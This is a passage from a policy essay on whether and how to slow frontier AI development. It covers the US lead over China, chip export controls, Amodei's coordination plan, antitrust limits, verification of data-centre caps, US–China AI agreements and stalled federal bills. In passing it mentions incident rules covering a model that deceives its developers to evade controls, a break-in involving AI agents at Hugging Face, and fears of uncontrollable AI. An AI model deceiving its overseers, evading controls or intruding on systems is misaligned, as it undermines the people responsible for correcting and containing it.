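Requiring six weeks of safety tests before every new training run would slow a company by about 25%, so on these figures the US could do this on its own for a year or two. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research would use up about a sixth of a three-month lead, and waiting 60–90 days would use up about two-thirds.

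The table probably understates how long the lead would last, because it assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress. Followers learn from a leader's products and published research, so they would slow down somewhat if the leader did. *America First* goes further and asks whether the US could control the pace of AI development alone. It points out that the case for coordination assumes China could overtake the US, and says only one country can currently produce a frontier model. But Chinese developers' ability to catch up within three months suggests that they can do more than copy, so it would be risky to assume that they could never take the lead.

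### Chip controls

The US could lengthen its lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" (computing power) (Chhabra, 2025). Anthropic has also warned that loopholes in American export controls could let China catch up by 2028. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in these controls as well as a safety argument for them.

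Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each year computing power grows fourfold and better methods make it three times as effective, so training becomes 12 times as powerful. A rival with equally good methods would be a little over three months behind if it had half the computing power, and 11 months behind if it had a tenth. Strict controls could therefore provide a good deal of time, as long as China couldn't make up the difference with better methods, smuggled chips or computers rented abroad.

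The Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they wanted to develop their own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind.

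If he is wrong about how far behind they are, the controls will stop working sooner. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum idea behind them that whoever first builds AI with human-level general ability wins. China also objects that the controls hold back its companies. In the racing model, the controls increase both the lead and the enmity, so they may make it safer for the US to slow down alone but make China less willing to slow down with it.

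### Whether winning makes a country safer

Abiri argues that countries weaken themselves when they drop safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it is meant to bring lasting leads, faster innovation and better security, but brings none of them. He argues that leads soon disappear because AI software spreads quickly. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, though these date from 2025.

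He thinks the harm from dropping safeguards can last much longer. He expects more cyberattacks and misinformation in the near term, easier access to bioweapons after that, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control. If each country drops its safeguards because it fears the others will, all of them end up in more danger.

If leads are short-lived, as Abiri argues, a country that falls behind for a few months can catch up again, which supports the case for caution. But this argument fails if self-improving AI can turn a small lead into a permanent one. People who expect that have the strongest reason both to race and to fear that nobody will control the winning system.

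Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics matter too. He sees no reason to assume the US would still control AI that was powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

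For a country that slows down, losing some ground on a general benchmark would matter less than losing the ability to defend power grids and hospitals against cyberattacks. Its government could therefore slow general development but continue work on cyber defence, although the same models are often used for both kinds of work.

Technology companies have also promoted the race argument for their own benefit. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending Trump's 2025 inauguration, telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." The investor Marc Andreessen used the same fear of China in an essay against AI safety regulation. Their financial interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but China could still be a serious rival.

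China also regulates its AI companies. Since August 2023, its regulators have required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of chatbot to the public. This can delay releases, as the long wait for Baidu's ERNIE Bot shows. But the rules mainly control what chatbots say, including about politics, and they don't limit the training of more powerful models. They are better evidence that Chinese companies wait for approval than that China would accept slower development of the most advanced models.

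Even a government that wants to stay ahead can adopt safeguards that don't delay training, such as incident reports, outside evaluations and staged releases. Some security measures may even protect its lead, because a rival that steals a finished model catches up immediately. The risk of falling behind is a much stronger argument against a long pause in training than against any of these measures.

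### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan is meant to remove the reasons for racing one by one. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has already committed to do. Amodei calls this the key step for verification, because a company can't easily trust a rival's promise to go slowly unless someone independent can see inside the rival's laboratory. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord have also agreed to hire outside auditors.

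In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress. This would address the race between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which is probably more intense from month to month than the race with China. A common limit would let each company slow down without losing customers to the others.

The third step is for the US and other democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order and that some may be much harder than others. If the second step succeeded and the third failed, the democracies could still slow down together, but only while their lead lasted.

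The Toda Peace Institute thinks Amodei relies too much on a coalition of democracies, arguing that such a coalition weakens its claim to legitimacy when it excludes other countries from writing the rules. The institute wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin a process on verification before the next major leap in AI capability. Including more countries would make the rules fairer to those that bear the risks of frontier models without building them. But it would probably be slow, and an agreement between the US and China would cover most of the world's frontier development.

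### Competition law

American competition law is an obstacle to the second step. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing on how much to produce, and Lawfare warns that it might prohibit a joint pause even if the pause prevented a catastrophe. According to Superville and Tang, Sacks told the companies that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it, which, taken literally, is the kind of agreement that could lead to an antitrust case against them.

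Antitrust law has good reasons to be suspicious of agreements among competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting guilt. Arguing that an agreement protects safety may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected the public from unsafe structures.

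Without an antitrust exemption, each company can still decide on its own to slow down, and companies can jointly ask the government to act. Sharing test methods or reports of dangerous incidents is also much less likely to break the law than agreeing on a limit to development speed. If Congress or a regulator set that limit, companies would be following the law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support for this reason.

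*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and proposes ways to structure safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. The suspicion is reasonable, since companies meeting to agree on a limit could also use those meetings to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. An exemption would be safer if it covered only specific safety measures, expired after a year or two and required a government official to attend the meetings.

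### Checking that rivals have slowed down

An international limit would work only if each country could detect cheating. Computing power is easier to check than research, because frontier training needs large numbers of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the US and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) It borrows three methods from the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons:

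- Each country would declare its largest data centres. Satellites can see them, and they give off unmistakable heat.
- Inspectors would keep an account of advanced chips, which come from only a few suppliers.
- Inspectors would visit declared sites regularly, and at short notice if they suspected cheating.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent for an AI treaty than it seems, because it let the US, China and three other countries keep their weapons, while an AI treaty would have to limit the leading countries themselves. North Korea also tested a bomb in 2006 after leaving the treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent, because American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases to confirm that both sides had destroyed the missiles it banned. It lasted until 2019, when the US withdrew and accused Russia of breaking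 it.

Satellite images also can't show whether a data centre is being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need records from the chips or access to the buildings, and both countries would worry about spying. A developer could try to hide its training by spreading it across many smaller sites, though it would still need the chips.

A limit on new data centres would slow progress without stopping it. If computing power stopped growing but methods kept improving threefold each year, training would still advance at a little under half its normal pace. The slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers need computing power to discover better methods.

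Verification can be useful without being perfect. In the first example, where racing was very dangerous, each country needed to be only about 56% sure that the other would slow down. But the equipment and procedures would take time to develop, so governments would have to start before they had agreed on a limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends that the US use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

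### What the US and China have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026. Xi said both countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI "is always under human control", while Trump had earlier posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In public, Xi was more open to limits than Trump, but his remark didn't commit China to any.

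After the summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The report on the agreement by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout (*Urgent*, 2026).

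Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Even if neither country slowed down, sharing test methods could make China's models safer without the US giving up any of its lead. But some tests would be too sensitive to share, since a good test for bioweapons skill can also show someone how to build a more dangerous model.

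The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but Bessent's account covered only military use.

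None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, but the incident channel could make a later limit more likely. If China had an accident like the one at Hugging Face and promptly told the US, both governments would learn something about the danger and whether they could believe each other. The dispute over chips remains unresolved. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

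## Why the majority view has not become federal law

Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow down, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring American developers to make frontier models safe. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The American laws that bind frontier developers come from California and New York, and the federal government has repeatedly tried to override such state laws.

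### State laws and the attempts to override them

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules keep measures with little effect on the budget out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made the moratorium a condition for states to receive federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

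Fewer senators opposed the moratorium than the margin suggests. Supporters such as Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. President Trump took up preemption, the federal overriding of state laws, in his December 2025 order. It told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so California's and New York's laws survived.

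California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a safety report with each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

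California and New York both enacted weaker laws than some legislators wanted. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over SB 1047. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal.

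The reporting rules may also miss some serious warnings. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death or injury, or if a model deceives its developers to evade controls. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so a company might not have to report a similar one unless the agents had also deceived the company. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

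### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The commitments are voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports, however, that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force.

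The companies have until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Reuters reported on 3 December that minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies may have to choose auditors before those standards are final. The accord will probably have almost no effect on the pace of development, because audits can happen while training continues and a voluntary agreement doesn't let anyone block a model.

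The government delays some releases without a law, as it did with GPT-5.6. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley said that the administration was already doing some testing "informally" and that he wanted to make sure it continued. Voters are therefore getting some of the government review they say they want. But an informal system can change whenever officials change their minds, and companies can't easily tell in advance what it will require.

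### What the federal bills would do

By early December, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of a nearly 300-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced the first version on 23 July with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised it.

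Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table compares their other main provisions.

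| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Developers need approval | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| Before staff use a model | – | – | Evaluators test it |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow | – | – | The regulator could require them |
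| Likely effect on development | Little, unless the government blocks a model | Later releases, but training can continue | Slower research, and possibly a cap on progress |

The MONITOR Act would delay public access to each new model until it was approved, but it would slow frontier development very little.

The SAFE AI Act could slow development itself, because a company's own staff would have to wait for each new model too. A six-week wait slows development by about a tenth in the earlier example where each new model greatly speeds up research.

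The draft would also let the regulator require companies to "specify ... and adhere to bounds" on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on inputs such as computing power. Hashim thinks this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. If the regulator let the length of tasks that models can handle grow fourfold a year instead of eightfold, progress would be a third slower. But the regulator could choose not to require such limits. A limit on computing power would be easier to check than one on capabilities.

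Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If AI kept improving at its current rate, models would by then handle tasks about 23 times as long as on the day the law passed. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after passage, so until the other provisions took effect, the law would rely heavily on one official's judgement.

The revised FRONTIER Act is weaker than the mandatory standards that most voters prefer. The other two are closer to the majority view. Roll Call also describes a bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require powerful models to have a "kill switch". A guaranteed off switch was the most popular idea in the AI Policy Institute's survey, but the bill hadn't reached a vote either.

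### The price of a national standard

Disagreement over preemption, or whether a federal law should override state laws, has made a bipartisan law harder to pass. Companies would rather follow one national rule than 50 state ones, and many Republicans agree. Safety advocates don't want to give up working state laws for a weak federal one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called Obernolte and Trahan's original draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts" (in a story carried by ArcaMax).

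The July version of the FRONTIER Act offered a compromise. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left states free to regulate how people use AI. Some Democrats and safety advocates still objected. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, although the two are still talking. He may have other reasons, but his absence fits the pattern of bills losing Democrats when they override state laws and Republicans when they do not.

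Senate negotiators were discussing another trade, which would override state laws in return for a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026)). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. In October she published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

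Voters would be unlikely to punish legislators for letting states regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 50% wanted states to regulate it until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% wanted states to keep that power indefinitely. Only 16% of respondents, and 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI. But the half who want states to act only until Congress does might accept preemption in exchange for a strong federal law.

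### Leaders and their voters

Republican leaders are much less willing to regulate AI than Republican voters, most of whom prefer mandatory standards to no regulation. Trump, who calls the danger a "hoax", has written that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson says companies "can self-police". Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he too wants the industry to design the rules first. Congress could then put some of them into law.

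The leaders can differ from their voters on AI because so few people base their vote on it. On the day Johnson made his remark, Republican senators hardly discussed AI regulation at their policy lunch, according to several who were there. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he saw no proposal close to a vote. A speaker or majority leader can usually keep a bill from the floor even if most members would support it, so the opposition of a few leaders can matter more than a large majority in a poll.

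Democratic leaders are more favourable, but in mid-September they hadn't agreed on a plan either. AI isn't an easy issue for either party to campaign on. Labow reports that 31% of adults approve of Trump's handling of AI, and 39% trust neither party to do a good job.

Congress is also generally slow to regulate technology. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, and a bill to protect children online has stalled repeatedly (ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026)). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment." It acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic, when people were already losing jobs or dying, but the break-in at Hugging Face evidently did not have the same effect.

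Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, which weakened one obstacle (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Bills that haven't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Unless Trump changes his mind, a safety law would need many Republican votes. Moran, for one, argues that Republicans should go into the 2028 election with an answer to voters' worries about AI.

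### What the industry's money bought

AI companies and investors have far more at stake in these bills than an ordinary voter, so they have more reason to spend money on them. Much of that money goes through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count by the writer Molly White cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

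The money came from two opposing networks. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Anthropic is a major backer of the other network, Public First, which campaigns for stricter safeguards.

Their most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, but he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

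In South Carolina's Senate race, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so its overall win rate is a poor measure of its influence. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than a candidate's position on AI safety.

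Journalists often combine these results with those of the cryptocurrency industry, which spent about twice as much. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries had been on the losing side in nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided. A later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), argues that crypto committees get much of their power from legislators' fear of them, and that these losses have reduced it. AI committees could inspire similar fear. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores might avoid sponsoring a safety bill even though the money doesn't reliably win elections, but nobody can count the bills prevented this way.

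Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the AI committees were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both remarks concern elections, but companies also lobby members of Congress directly, and a company that supports regulation in public can ask for a weak version in private.

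In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is now. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, according to The Next Web.

Many voters have money in AI too. About 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth is in those shares, Axios reports. If they fell by 15% after Congress passed a strict law, Americans would lose about 5% of their wealth. Legislators have reason to avoid blame for such a loss, though there is little direct evidence that this concern has decided anyone's vote. The risk is a better argument against a long pause than against safety tests, which would let companies keep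 building and selling AI.

### The case for waiting

Congress's failure to act doesn't necessarily mean it is ignoring voters. People elect representatives partly to study technical questions for them, and most voters have never read an AI bill or seen what an unreleased model can do. A legislator who concludes from the evidence that a popular rule, such as mandatory testing, would do more harm than good should vote against it. This defence is stronger for a legislator who can explain what is wrong with the rule than for one who hasn't looked into it.

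Congress also can't tell from support for "rules" which bill to pass. Someone who wants mandatory standards could reasonably prefer licences for each model, government evaluators inside companies, or private auditors. The 80% who accepted slower development in Gallup's poll could easily split over these options, and some might prefer no new law to the version they liked least. Such disagreement is a good reason for Congress to debate the bills, but a less persuasive reason never to vote on one, since legislators settle similar disagreements over taxes and health care.

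The more serious worry is that an early law could aim at the wrong target and be hard to change. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of strong encryption, so software companies built deliberately weak versions for foreign customers. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but the weak options stayed in much software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use them to break into supposedly secure connections. An AI law could have similar effects if it required a test or set a computing threshold that soon became outdated.

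*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the federal government's fear that overregulation would discourage AI development, but finds growing agreement that developers should publish safety frameworks. Congress could require these frameworks and incident reports with little risk of regulating the wrong things, because both would show legislators what any later rules need to address. Licences and limits on capabilities would be harder to get right. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors say they have built it "to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). An agency can usually change a rule faster than Congress can amend a law, but leaving the details to agencies would give wide discretion to a government that most Americans don't trust to regulate AI well.
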